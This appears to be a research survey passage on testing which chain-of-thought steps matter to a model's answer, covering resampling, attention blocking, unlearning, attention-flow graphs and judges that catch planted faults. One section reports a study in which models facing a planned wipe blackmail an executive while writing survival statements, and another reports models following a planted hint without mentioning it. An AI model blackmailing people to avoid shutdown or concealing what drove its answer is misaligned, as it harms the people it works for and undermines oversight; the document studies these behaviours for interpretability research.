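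Another measure links pairs of sentences by blocking all attention to one sentence, keeping the rest of the text as it was, and recording how much the model's predictions change in each later sentence. In the hexadecimal trace, the strongest links ran from sentence 12, where the model decides to recheck its first answer, to sentence 43, where it gives 19 bits as the new result, and to sentence 66, where it explains the leading zeros.

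These links agreed only weakly with those from resampling. The mean rank correlation was about 0.20, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A sentence's receiver-head score had a similar correlation with its effect on later sentences, 0.22 under resampling and 0.19 under attention blocking. Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention measures direct effects, while resampling measures total effects. Blocking also puts the model in a situation that did not occur in training, and estimates from 100 rollouts contain a lot of noise. Still, these correlations are too low for attention scores to replace resampling for deciding whether a particular sentence matters.

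### Plans and checks as control dependence

A program slicer would choose quite different sentences from the hexadecimal trace. Working back from 19, it would collect the value 419,430, the products and sums behind it, and the powers of two. It would take nothing from sentence 13, a plan that supplies no value. The rules for drawing dependency arrows determine whether that sentence belongs in a slice of the trace. Liu and colleagues' instructions would probably exclude it, since the conversion can be derived without the plan. Bogdan and Macar also had GPT-4o list dependencies, but they told it to count a plan as something a later calculation uses.

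One interpretation is that plans and doubts work like branches in a program. They affect which steps come next without supplying any values, so a slice based on data dependence alone would miss them.

Bogdan and Macar's resampling results for pairs of sentences are consistent with this. For each pair, they measured how often the later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appeared in rollouts that kept the earlier sentence. They then subtracted how often it appeared in rollouts that resampled the earlier sentence. In one trace, the model worked out how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book.

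| Earlier sentence | Later sentence | Change in the chance that the later one appears |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to count the 4s in the units place | Starts with the 4s | +0.39 |
| Remarks that the difference seems large | Decides to go through each step again | +0.32 |
| Adds up the 4s and gets 187 | Decides to check the hundreds place again | −0.22 |

The last row shows that a calculation can also affect whether a check happens, so a step can have both roles. More checking didn't help here. The model had counted 48 pages ending in 4 when there are 49, and its final answer was wrong.

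The comparison with control dependence is still an interpretation. Testing it would mean separating a plan's effect on which steps occur from its effect on how the model uses them. A researcher could replace sentence 13 with one of the unsuccessful alternatives, paste in the finished conversion to 419,430 and let the model continue. If the plan mattered only because it started the conversion, the model should reach 19 as often as it does after the original plan and the same conversion. A researcher could also add control arrows to the dependency graphs of new traces and check whether the resulting slices better predict which sentences have high counterfactual importance.

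### How partial traces raise the chance of success

A calculation can score low simply because it is predictable, even if the model needs it. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a long multiplication that the model always gets right but can't skip.

Bachmann and colleagues measure the potential of a partial trace, the chance that the model reaches the correct answer when it continues from that point. The change in potential over a step is the step's advantage, with the correct answer as the target. They estimate each potential from 128 rollouts.

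They prove that the average potential across all traces that end correctly rises or stays the same. Individual traces are much less regular. The table covers correct traces for 2024 mathematics competition problems that the model didn't always solve.

| Model | Steady rise | Sharp fall | Sharp rise | Rise only near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 5% | 40% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 9.5% | 62% | 14% |
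| Llama-3.1-70B | 17% | 40% | 37% | 5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 15% | 41% | 55% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 18% | 36% | 0% |

Many of the sharp rises are easy to understand. In a geometry problem, Qwen2.5-7B's potential fell when the model tried an inequality that gave too loose a bound. It rose when the model noticed that two of the lengths must be equal, and again when it found the root of an equation. The last sharp rise came at simple arithmetic, just after the model had reliably done harder arithmetic. So a calculation can also be a turning point if the model often gets it wrong. Plans may rank high in Bogdan and Macar's data partly because the model they studied could calculate well but often chose the wrong approach.

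When potential rose only near the end of a trace, the model had usually guessed the answer. In one trace from Qwen3-0.6B, potential did not increase during a long stretch of reasoning. The trace then ended with the correct answer, 80, and a statement that the reasoning didn't support that answer. A reader might still draw a convincing dependency graph for such a trace, although the earlier steps hadn't made the correct answer any more likely.

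Useful steps can also help a different model. Qwen3-0.6B solved more competition problems when it continued from partial traces by the much larger Qwen3-32B, and it also improved with traces from gpt-oss-20b. Even the first 20% of a trace clearly helped. In a second experiment, two Qwen2.5 models continued from solutions that Qwen3-235B had written up after finishing its reasoning. Those results are less informative about reasoning traces, because the beginning of a polished solution may already reflect everything the larger model worked out.

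### Hand-made edits compared with resampling

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether hand-written edits give the same results as text the model generates. In their main scenario, the model acts as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the model that afternoon. Some models respond with blackmail.

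The team inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concerns. Some were handwritten, some came from another model's traces, and some came from the same model in a different context. For the on-policy version, they sampled many next sentences from the model and kept those with the intended meaning.

The off-policy sentences mostly had little effect on how often the model chose blackmail. The resampled ones had larger and more consistent effects, and some eliminated blackmail. Macar and colleagues suggested in a 2026 talk that outside edits trigger error correction, so the model ignores or overwrites them.

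The team also examined the text just before and after each inserted sentence. The table shows how often the model ignored the sentence and how often it changed its plan. In the remaining cases, it acknowledged the sentence but kept to its plan.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
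| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

The model ignored resampled sentences less often than handwritten ones in the blackmail scenario, but more often on mathematics problems. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. Their results therefore give good reason to distrust handwritten edits in decisions like the blackmail case, but weaker reason to reject the experiments that altered numbers in calculations.

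Resampled sentences have more effect than handwritten ones because their wording fits the context better. Who wrote the sentence doesn't matter, since an identical one typed by a researcher would have the same effect. A resampled sentence usually responds to the one before it, while a handwritten remark such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go almost anywhere. The team also had an AI agent choose sentences to which the model assigned a high probability, but these still had less effect than resampled ones.

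### Content that keeps coming back

Resampling a step once may not remove its content. If the model replaces S2 with "She starts with three full boxes", it will probably work out 3 × 12 = 36 in the next sentence, and S2 will seem unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore repeat the process:

1. Resample the trace from the chosen sentence onward.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the original.
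3. If it is close enough, add one to the count and resample from there.
4. Stop when no close match appears, or after a set number of rounds.

The count is the sentence's resilience. The final rollouts provide a stricter measure, which Macar and colleagues call counterfactual++ importance:

```
importance++ = KL( answers when the content never appears from that point on
                   ‖ answers when the original sentence is kept )
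```

They applied both measures to four open-weight models, using 20 traces from each that ended in blackmail. Many of these traces contain statements about survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", which look like the reason for the blackmail. These statements had the lowest resilience of any type and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only 0.001 to 0.003. If the outcome were just blackmail or no blackmail, a divergence of 0.002 would be like the probability of blackmail changing from 50% to 53%. Inserting more statements about survival also made almost no difference, whether or not the model had written them.

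Sentences that planned the blackmail had much higher counterfactual++ importance. This partly results from how the measure is defined, because a trace that never mentions threatening the executive is unlikely to end in a threat.

Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival are probably rationalizations, but they don't take this as proof that self-preservation played no part. The emails about the planned wipe stay in the prompt during every rollout, so the model could still act on them without writing down a reason, just as it can multiply 3 by 12 from the question when S2 is missing.

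### Influence spread over many steps

Sometimes no single step has much effect. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that pointed to a wrong answer. They chose 40 traces that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question and had the model continue from longer and longer parts of each trace.

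The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The hint apparently influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and when to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces with a hint. The hinted answer was bound to become somewhat more common, since every chosen trace ends with it. Traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would make a useful comparison.

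*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports that models also come to agree with a user gradually, based on more than 200,000 rollouts from four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. A test that changes one sentence at a time might not find any important sentence in these traces.

### Cost and weak spots

Sampling 100 rollouts from each sentence of a 144-sentence trace takes 14,400 continuations. Bachmann and colleagues give a formula for the number of tokens, assuming that new traces are about as long as the original. If the trace is 4,000 tokens long,

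```
tokens  ≈  rollouts × starting points × length of trace / 2
        =  100 × 144 × 4,000 / 2
        =  28.8 million
```

They reduced the computation by testing only 15 points in most traces. Here, that would take about 3.8 million tokens, even with 128 rollouts at each point.

Another way to save computing power is to combine many traces. In a study of hiring decisions, Macar and colleagues collected 500 traces for each version of a résumé, took one rollout from each sentence, and averaged the results over groups of similar sentences. For one résumé, noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" almost always came before a rejection but had hardly any effect, because the earlier text had already determined the decision. This method shows how a type of sentence usually affects the decision,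 but not how a sentence affected it in a particular trace.

In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) remove each step once and measure how the probability of every later step changes, without generating any new text. This takes about 150 passes through the model for a trace of 144 steps and a short question. On school mathematics problems, their scores matched the model's behavior up to 15–30% better than scores from blocking attention. But the method keeps the later text fixed and leaves a gap where the step was, so it has the same weaknesses as other deletion tests.

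Even 100 rollouts can be too few. If only ten of them contain a different sentence and six of those reach 28, the true rate could be from about 26% to 88%. Bogdan and Macar warn that importance scores are unreliable in such cases. Chance also inflates the scores, because a divergence can't be negative. If there are two possible answers and ten filtered rollouts are compared with 100 that keep the sentence, a sentence with no effect would score about 0.055 on average. This could make calculations look more important than they are, since the model usually writes them the same way each time.

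The similarity filter may have the opposite effect. The sentences "3 × 12 = 36" and "3 × 12 = 46" differ by one digit, so their embeddings may be similar enough for the filter to exclude the wrong calculation from the comparison. A paraphrase of the correct calculation could count as different. The cutoff of 0.8 is the median similarity in Bogdan and Macar's data. Repeating the analysis with several cutoffs, and using a script to compare the numbers in calculations, would show how much the ranking of plans over calculations depends on the filter.

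That ranking also comes from two small open-weight models and a few traces. The blackmail experiments included much larger models, but mainly in one invented scenario. Stronger models may make fewer mistakes on the same problems, leaving less variation for resampling to measure. Harder problems would restore some of that variation, but their longer traces would take more compute to resample.

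## Checking the result with readers and model judges

Resampling one long trace can take thousands of rollouts, while a person or a language model can read it in minutes. Any slice drawn from the text relies on one of these readers to identify the dependences. Some researchers have compared readers' judgments with the results of experiments on the model that wrote the trace. Others have planted faults in traces to see which faults readers notice.

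### People looking for a dependence

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence a model relied on when it wrote a later one. The study used 30 traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for 15 school mathematics problems.

The team looked for dependences by removing one sentence from a trace, keeping the others and having the model regenerate a chosen later sentence. The model ran at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely next token, so only the removal could change the result. Another model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences out of 10. A rating of 2 or less counted as a dependence, and a rating of 8 or more counted as no dependence. They excluded cases with ratings in between.

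Eighty people with university degrees then answered the same 50 questions. For each question, they read a trace up to the target sentence and had to pick, from four marked earlier sentences, the only one that would change the target if it were missing. As a hint, they also saw how the target would begin without that sentence.

Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. Scientific background, familiarity with reasoning traces and time spent on a question made no difference. At least half the participants agreed on an option for 25 questions, but that option was right on only ten of them, compared with about six for guessing.

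Accuracy was 37.8% on DeepSeek's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's. The Qwen figure is below chance, which suggests that people were choosing wrong options that looked right rather than just guessing.

### What the 50 questions measured

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One of the four options repeats the facts of the problem, including the 60 metres, but the correct option is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model started to plan its solution instead of writing the target sentence. Removing the sentence that repeats the facts had no such effect, presumably because the model could still find the number in the question. The test therefore marked that option wrong, although it is a sensible source for the number. Here, as elsewhere, removing one sentence at a time misses a dependency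 when the model has another source for the same information.

In another trace, the model works out that 16 glasses cost $64 and then writes, "Wait, is that right?" The correct option is the trace's opening, "Okay, let's see," seventeen sentences earlier. When that sentence was missing, the model went straight on to state the total. Few readers would guess that the opening affects whether the model checks its work.

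These examples show that the test measures influence on the wording of one sentence, not on the answer. The 15 problems were easy for the models, which solved them all and would probably have solved most of them after any of the removals. A sentence could therefore count as a cause even if the answer didn't depend on it, and a sentence that affected the answer through some later step would not count.

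At temperature zero, a slight change in the text can switch the model between two continuations that are almost equally likely. The three wrong options are a partial control for this, since removing any of them left the target much the same. But only repeated rollouts at a normal temperature would show whether the marked sentence had a large effect or a small one that was just enough to switch the continuation.

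Each question also has only one marked cause, which makes the task simpler than drawing a whole graph. The target may depend on several sentences, including some that weren't among the options, and a reader drawing the graph has to find them all without a hint. The study is good evidence that people can't predict how a model's next sentence will change when an earlier one is removed, but weaker evidence about whether they can find the steps behind an answer.

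### Judges looking for turning points

Du and colleagues tested readers against each step's advantage, which is how much the step changes the model's chance of reaching a target answer. They estimated it from 50 rollouts per step, usually with the model's original answer as the target. In the geometry trace with the sign error, the model first writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup, and its chance of reaching the target answer doesn't change. Later it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. It then finds the sign error, and the chance rises from about 52% to 94%. The later doubt is more specific, but a model can also express specific doubts about correct steps.

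Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it changes the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Fifty rollouts per step are too few to test each step separately, because a comparison of that size reliably detects only changes of about 28 points or more. They therefore looked for places where the chance jumps from one steady level to another, and pooled the rollouts on each side. A steady stretch of 25 steps provides 1,250 rollouts. They used half the rollouts to find the jumps, and the other half confirmed 97–99% of them. When they tested each step separately, only 10–36% of the results held up. The pooling method can misclassify a gradual rise as a jump, but most traces didn't contain such rises.

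By this definition, about 2% of the steps that Qwen3-1.7B wrote with thinking mode off were consequential, compared with about 0.5% with thinking mode on.

Four Qwen models then acted as judges. Each saw the question, the correct answer, the full trace and one step, and had to rate that step's advantage from −1 to 1. Plain accuracy would be a poor way to score them, since a judge that never flagged anything would be right about 98% of the time. Du and colleagues used the area under the precision–recall curve instead. Precision is the share of flagged steps that really are consequential, and recall is the share of consequential steps that the judge flags. The area is roughly the average precision as one goes down the judge's ranking and reaches each consequential step. Suppose two steps out of 100 are consequential, and the judge ranks them first and tenth:

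```
precision on reaching the first    =  1 / 1   =  1.0
precision on reaching the second   =  2 / 10  =  0.2
score                              =  (1.0 + 0.2) / 2  =  0.6
```

A random ranking scores about 0.02 over many traces, which is simply the share of steps that are consequential.

Even a perfect judge wouldn't score 1, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts and some are wrong. To estimate a realistic ceiling, Du and colleagues used the advantages measured in half of the rollouts to predict the labels computed from the other half. This scored about 0.6, while the best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065.

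Fine-tuning critics on measured traces helped, but mostly when they judged traces that ended in a wrong answer. They scored 0.28 to 0.30 on those traces, about half the ceiling. On traces that ended in the right answer, they scored only 0.07 to 0.10, although the ceiling was similar. This may be because the step that states the final answer is often consequential in wrong traces, so a critic can score well by flagging it without following the reasoning.

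The judges had at most 32 billion parameters, and their scores rose with size, from 0.021 for the smallest to 0.065 for Qwen3.6-27B. The prompt also mattered. When the judges estimated the probability of the answer before and after each step, and the researchers took the difference, even the larger judges did no better than chance. A leading commercial model with a well-designed prompt might do considerably better.

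However, no judge can work out advantage from the trace alone, because advantage depends on what else the model might have written. The imaginary model in the pen example always reaches 28, so S2 has an advantage of zero. Suppose a weaker model gets 3 × 12 right in half its attempts, and reaches 28 only in those attempts. It could write the same trace, but S2 would have an advantage of 0.5. A judge would have to know which model wrote the trace and how often that model makes such mistakes. Critics trained on one model's traces can learn some of this, which may partly explain why they did better.

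A trace can look like deliberation even when none of its steps affects the answer. In a related experiment, Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking mode on, 100 online posts whose writers ask whether they behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of the model's traces had at least one consequential step. When the prompt added that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong, only 15% did. These traces were still nearly as long (16 steps on average instead of 19) and could include arguments for both sides, but the answer was usually settled from the start.

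### Planted faults in reasoning

Measuring what a model relied on takes many rollouts, but a judge can be tested without them by planting a fault in a trace, because the location of the fault is already known. This is the original use of mutation testing, which is to check how well tests catch faults. Here the trace is the program and the judge is the test, and the judge kills a mutant by reporting the planted fault.

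*C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) started with 450 solutions to mathematics problems in which people had marked every step as correct. A language model rewrote one step near the middle of each solution so that it conflicted with the steps before it. One change replaced "5! = 120" with "4! = 24", which is true but doesn't fit the earlier steps. In one test, judges saw a single step with everything before it and said whether it followed. In another, they saw the whole solution and had to find the faulty step.

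| Judge | One step: faults caught | One step: false alarms | Whole solution: error reported | Whole solution: right step found | Whole solution: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

The false alarms come from the same solutions without the planted fault. Counting them changes the judges' ranking, because DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most faults in single steps but also rejected almost three in ten correct steps. When judging whole solutions, all three judges reported errors in at least 40% of the correct ones, so such a report was weak evidence of an error. When they missed the exact step, they tended to blame an earlier one. O4-mini, the only judge whose mistakes Mittal and Arike analyzed by wording, missed more faults in prose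 than in equations. All three models date from 2025, and newer judges may be more accurate.

### Missing steps

Judges have more trouble noticing missing steps. Mittal and Arike also deleted between 10% and 70% of the steps in the middle part of each solution and asked judges to rate the reasoning's completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% deleted, the judges' average ratings were still between 2.9 and 3.3. GPT-4.1 gave an average of 2.2 when it could also see the original solution and the deleted steps. The size of the overrating is uncertain because GPT-4.1's rating is also a model's opinion, and some of the deleted steps may have been unnecessary.

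People also have difficulty noticing a missing step. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 participants one explanation of a moral judgment about a scene and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. When the explanation contradicted itself, 69% reported an error, and when it included an invented detail, 66% did. When a necessary step was missing, only 39% reported an error, compared with 16% when the explanation had none. Confident wording made people less likely to report errors.

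Six models that judged the same explanations also had the most trouble with missing steps, catching between 30% and 68% of them. Changing the judge's instructions from a general question about errors to a list of error types raised the share of missing steps it caught from 31% to 79%, while the false-alarm rate stayed at 20%. A prompt specifically about missing steps raised the share to 90%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 50%.

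The pattern also appears outside reasoning traces. In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) planted faults in class diagrams, which show the main concepts in a software system and how they relate. Model judges compared each diagram with a written description of the system. The judges caught 96–98% of the additions from an unrelated subject but only 62–73% of the removals. They caught 82.4% overall, across 547 mutants and six combinations of model and prompt.

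A judge can also score well at catching planted faults by reporting many problems, because a longer list is more likely to include the planted fault by luck. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex each caught about 87% of the faults planted in the diagrams. But when people checked the problems that the two models reported in unaltered diagrams, 64% of GPT-5.3 Codex's were valid, compared with 36% of GPT-5 mini's.

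These results matter for slicing because a slice is a trace with steps removed. Li and colleagues had GPT-5 decide whether the steps on a path were enough to derive the answer, a kind of judgment that models tend to make too generously. Their other test had the original model answer again from the shortened text, so it doesn't have this weakness.

### Making the faults fair

A planted fault may do no harm, in which case a judge is right to ignore it. Delcourt and colleagues examined 79 difficult mutants by hand and found that ten had little negative effect. Removing a step is especially likely to be harmless, since a reader can often fill the gap. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have considered the missing step too obvious to mention.

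For formal logic, software can rule out many harmless changes. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a method that alters one step, recalculates all the later steps from it, and rejects the example if a symbolic prover finds that the altered conclusion still follows from the earlier steps. Recalculating the later steps also makes the trace more natural. In the solutions that Mittal and Arike altered, the later steps still matched the original version, so a judge could notice the conflict by reading on.

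A fair test also needs changes that should make no difference. *EST-PRM* (2026) applies two of these to process reward models, which score individual steps of reasoning and often guide training. One adds redundant steps, such as restatements. The other reorders the steps without putting any step before one it depends on. If either change alters the judge's verdict, the judge is responding to length or position instead of logic.

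### Grading a tool that draws dependency graphs

The same approach could grade the models that extract dependency graphs from traces. Unlike a comparison between models, it could reveal a mistake that they all make, because the tester knows the correct graph in advance. The traces could come from short programs translated into English, with a slicer providing the arrows. For the pen trace, suitable changes include:

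| Change | Correct effect on the graph |
|---|---|
| S4 becomes 12 − 8 = 4, and the later numbers change to match | S4 no longer uses S2 |
| S2 disappears | No earlier step supplies the 36 in S4 |
| A new step says that the shop closes at six | The new step has no arrows |
| S3 moves to the end of the trace | The arrows stay the same |

A tool that misses the change to S4 is probably assuming that each calculation uses the one before it. The new step and the moved step test for false arrows. Each type of change needs its own score, since a tool could get a high average by handling many irrelevant additions and still overlook missing steps. The tester also has to decide whether control dependences count. In the trace with the failed check, leaving out the arrow from S5 to S6 is correct under the instructions of Liu and colleagues, but wrong if the tool is supposed to record why S6 happened.

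### Right about the argument, wrong about the model

A tool could pass this test and still misdescribe the model, because the test only measures how well the tool reads arguments. The same distinction limits what Levy and colleagues and Du and colleagues show about graphs drawn from text. Neither study asked readers to identify logical support, so neither shows that such graphs are wrong about the argument. In the sprint example, the sentence that gives the distance logically supports "Each sprint is 60 meters", whatever the model did when that sentence was missing. Similarly, a step can be logically necessary and have an advantage of zero.

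A graph of logical support can help someone check a proof or shorten an explanation. But the graph alone can't show that the model's answer depended on the steps in the slice, because that requires an experiment on the model.

Logical support may still be a good first guess at which steps a model depends on. When Zhu, Wang and Sui changed numbers in long multiplications, their small model usually followed the new values. Deleting the off-path steps in Liu and colleagues' graphs usually made little difference to accuracy. Readers seem to do worst with remarks, doubts and changes of direction, because there are few clues in the text about what the model would have done without them.

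A more direct test would be to ask readers which steps would change the answer if altered. It would use problems that the model can't solve without writing out its reasoning, and compare the readers' predictions with rollouts in which the model rewrites everything after the altered step. Because this measures necessity instead of advantage, a predictable calculation such as S2 could still count as important.

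If readers did well, researchers could use a slice drawn from the text to decide which steps to test first. If the slice contains 30 of a trace's 150 steps, testing only those takes about a fifth as many rollouts as testing every step. They would still have to test a random sample of the other 120, because any step that the reasoning depends on but the reader missed would be among them.

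## Checking the result against signals inside the network

Hiding the question stops a model from looking up facts there, but no edit to the text removes what the model learned in training, such as that 3 × 12 is 36. If the answer is still 28 after someone alters S2, the model may never have used the step, or it may have supplied the original fact from memory, and experiments on the text can't show which.

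With an open-weight model, a researcher can also examine and change the network itself. Its weights are numbers learned in training that stay the same from one question to the next, while its activations are numbers it computes as it processes a particular text. Changing the weights may remove a fact that editing the text leaves in place. Activations and attention may show what information the network used at each step.

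### Erasing a step from the weights

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, used machine unlearning, which is further training that makes a model less likely to produce a chosen text. Their method, Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning steps (FUR), works as follows:

1. Have the model answer a multiple-choice question directly, then again after writing a trace. Continue only if the two answers agree.
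2. Train the model against the content words of one sentence of the trace. Change only the part of each layer that earlier research has linked to stored facts, and hold the model's predictions steady on four unrelated steps.
3. Ask the changed model the question again, without a trace. If the answer is different, count the step as faithful.
4. Go back to the original model and repeat with the next sentence.

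A trace counts as faithful if at least one of its steps does.

Unlike mutation testing, FUR changes the interpreter rather than the program, as if someone broke Python's multiplication instead of editing line 2. Deleting line 2 from the program leaves no other source for `total`, and FUR tries to do the same for traces, so that removing a step leaves the model no other source for its content. It assumes that unlearning removes the target and nothing else.

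The team tested four models from the Llama, Mistral and Phi families on about 230 questions from each of four sets. They compared FUR with a text experiment that planted a mistake in one step and had the model answer from the altered trace. Each cell gives the share of traces in which at least one unlearned step changed the answer, followed by the corresponding share for planted mistakes.

| Model | ARC-Challenge (science) | OpenbookQA (science) | Sports | StrategyQA (general knowledge) |
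|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 40% / 16% | 44% / 18% | 29% / 30% | 31% / 32% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% / 31% | 69% / 46% | 65% / 65% | 71% / 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% / 32% | 60% / 36% | 45% / 37% | 48% / 30% |
| Phi-3-mini | 39% / 28% | 46% / 38% | 54% / 52% | 22% / 50% |

Unlearning changed answers more often than the text experiments did in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and Tutek and colleagues suggest that text experiments may underestimate how faithful traces are. Unlearning a single step changed the answer less often, for between 8% and 32% of steps, depending on the model and question set.

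The two tests measure different things. After a planted mistake, the model still has a trace to read, while after unlearning it answers without one. FUR therefore shows that a step's content matters when the model answers directly, not that the model used the written step. Tutek and colleagues assume that the model reasons the same way with and without a trace if its answers agree, but it can easily reach the same one of four options by different reasoning. They also avoided arithmetic because it is harder to unlearn than facts, so the pen trace would be a poor candidate for FUR.

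### Unlearning an irrelevant sentence

Tutek and colleagues checked the unlearning for side effects. On average, the changed models gave the same answers as the originals to about 95% or more of 20 other questions, and their scores on a general exam fell by at most 0.3 points. Answers changed more often when the unlearning was stronger, with a correlation of about 0.93, which the team took as a sign that the traces were generally faithful. But stronger unlearning also does more damage. In a trial with 30 OpenbookQA questions, the strongest setting for Llama-3.2-3B changed the answer for 97% of traces and about 29% of the answers to other questions.

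*Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues, 2026) added the missing control. On a question about which object refracts light, the model chose eyeglasses. Unlearning the step that calls eyeglasses a great example changed the answer, but so did unlearning an unrelated sentence about things that take decades to decompose. The table shows the average share of traces in which unlearning changed the answer, across the same four question sets.

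| Model | Actual steps | Same words in random order | Irrelevant steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 67.6% | 51.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 8B | 36.3% | 24.7% | 22.1% |
| Llama 70B | 22.8% | 20.4% | 20.9% |

For the largest model, actual steps barely differed from irrelevant ones. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to reach an answer. They also used the 8B model's learning rates for the 70B model, which may not have suited it.

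Irrelevant unlearning mostly passed the check on other questions, yet it changed the answer for a fifth or more of the traces. The way FUR counts helps to explain this, because one changed answer is enough for the whole trace. Suppose a trace has eight steps and each round of unlearning has a 3% chance of changing the answer by accident. If the accidents are independent, then

```
P( at least one changed answer )  =  1 − 0.97⁸  ≈  0.22
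```

Subtracting the control rate may not give the true rate, since unlearning some sentences disturbs the weights more than unlearning others. For a single step, one could unlearn many irrelevant sentences in turn and count the step only if unlearning it lowers the answer's probability more than unlearning nearly all of those sentences does.

FUR may also be difficult to apply to long traces. *CiPO* (2026), which proposes another unlearning method for reasoning models, argues that the kind of unlearning FUR uses tends to damage those models' basic reasoning abilities.

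### Following attention to the answer

In *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) measure the model's attention, instead of relying on a reader, to find what each part of a trace uses. Their method, FlowTracer, produces a graph that is closer to a measured dependency graph than the ones readers draw. Each token is a node with an arrow to every later token, and each arrow's weight is the attention from the later token to the earlier one, averaged over the middle third of the layers.

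Many of these arrows lead to text that has little influence on the answer. FlowTracer therefore works backward to find how much of each token's influence reaches the answer, and adjusts the weights to match:

```
reach(answer)    =  1
reach(i)         =  sum, over every later token k, of  weight(i→k) × reach(k)

new weight(i→k)  =  weight(i→k) × reach(k) / reach(i)
```

This example treats each step of the pen trace as a single token and leaves out S1 and S5. Its attention weights are 0.5 from S2 to S3, 0.8 from S2 to S4, 0.1 from S2 to the answer, 0.05 from S3 to the answer and 0.8 from S4 to the answer.

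```
reach(S4)  =  0.8
reach(S3)  =  0.05
reach(S2)  =  0.5 × 0.05  +  0.8 × 0.8  +  0.1 × 1  =  0.765
```

Before the adjustment, the remark about the colour receives 0.5 of the 1.4 leaving S2, or 36%. Afterwards, it receives 0.025 of 0.765, or about 3%. FlowTracer then sends one unit of flow forward from the question using the new weights and ranks the tokens by how much passes through them. The result resembles a backward slice in which each token also has a strength.

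Dong and colleagues built FlowTracer to improve reinforcement learning. They gave the 40% of tokens with the highest flow 1.5 times the usual weight in training. With responses limited to about 1,000 tokens, this raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems from 39.4% to 43.4%. Choosing tokens by attention alone gave 41.3%. A gain from training is only indirect evidence that the answers depended on the chosen tokens.

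A masking experiment provides more direct evidence. The team blocked attention to a fifth of the tokens in Qwen3-4B-Base's reasoning on school mathematics problems and had the model regenerate its answer.

| Tokens blocked | Answer changed | Changed between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

High-flow tokens clearly mattered more than the others. But the ranking comes from attention and the experiment blocks attention, so blocking the top tokens probably removes more attention in total than blocking the others. A better control would block tokens that receive as much attention but have little flow to the answer. The experiment also tests tokens rather than the arrows between them, so it doesn't show that any particular route carried information from one step to another.

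FlowTracer assumes that attention reflects use. An attention weight shows how strongly the network draws on a position, but not what information it takes. Many of the high-flow tokens were punctuation marks and line breaks, where the network seems to gather information from earlier text, so an arrow from the full stop after S4 could represent the result of S4 or something gathered from S2. Dong and colleagues don't claim that attention fully explains a model's reasoning.

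### Predicting which steps can be removed

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, looked for a sign of importance in the activations at each step. They define importance through deletion, by searching for a short set of steps that meets two conditions. Given only those steps, the model must reach the correct answer in at least four of five attempts. The shortened trace must also be text that the model could plausibly have written, which they measure with perplexity:

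```
attainability  =  1 − ( perplexity of kept steps − perplexity of full trace )
                      / ( perplexity of answering at once − perplexity of full trace )
```

If the perplexity is 3 with the kept steps, 2 with the full trace and 12 when the model answers at once, the attainability is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, which is above the minimum of 0.8. This second condition excludes a "trace" that merely states the answer to a hard problem.

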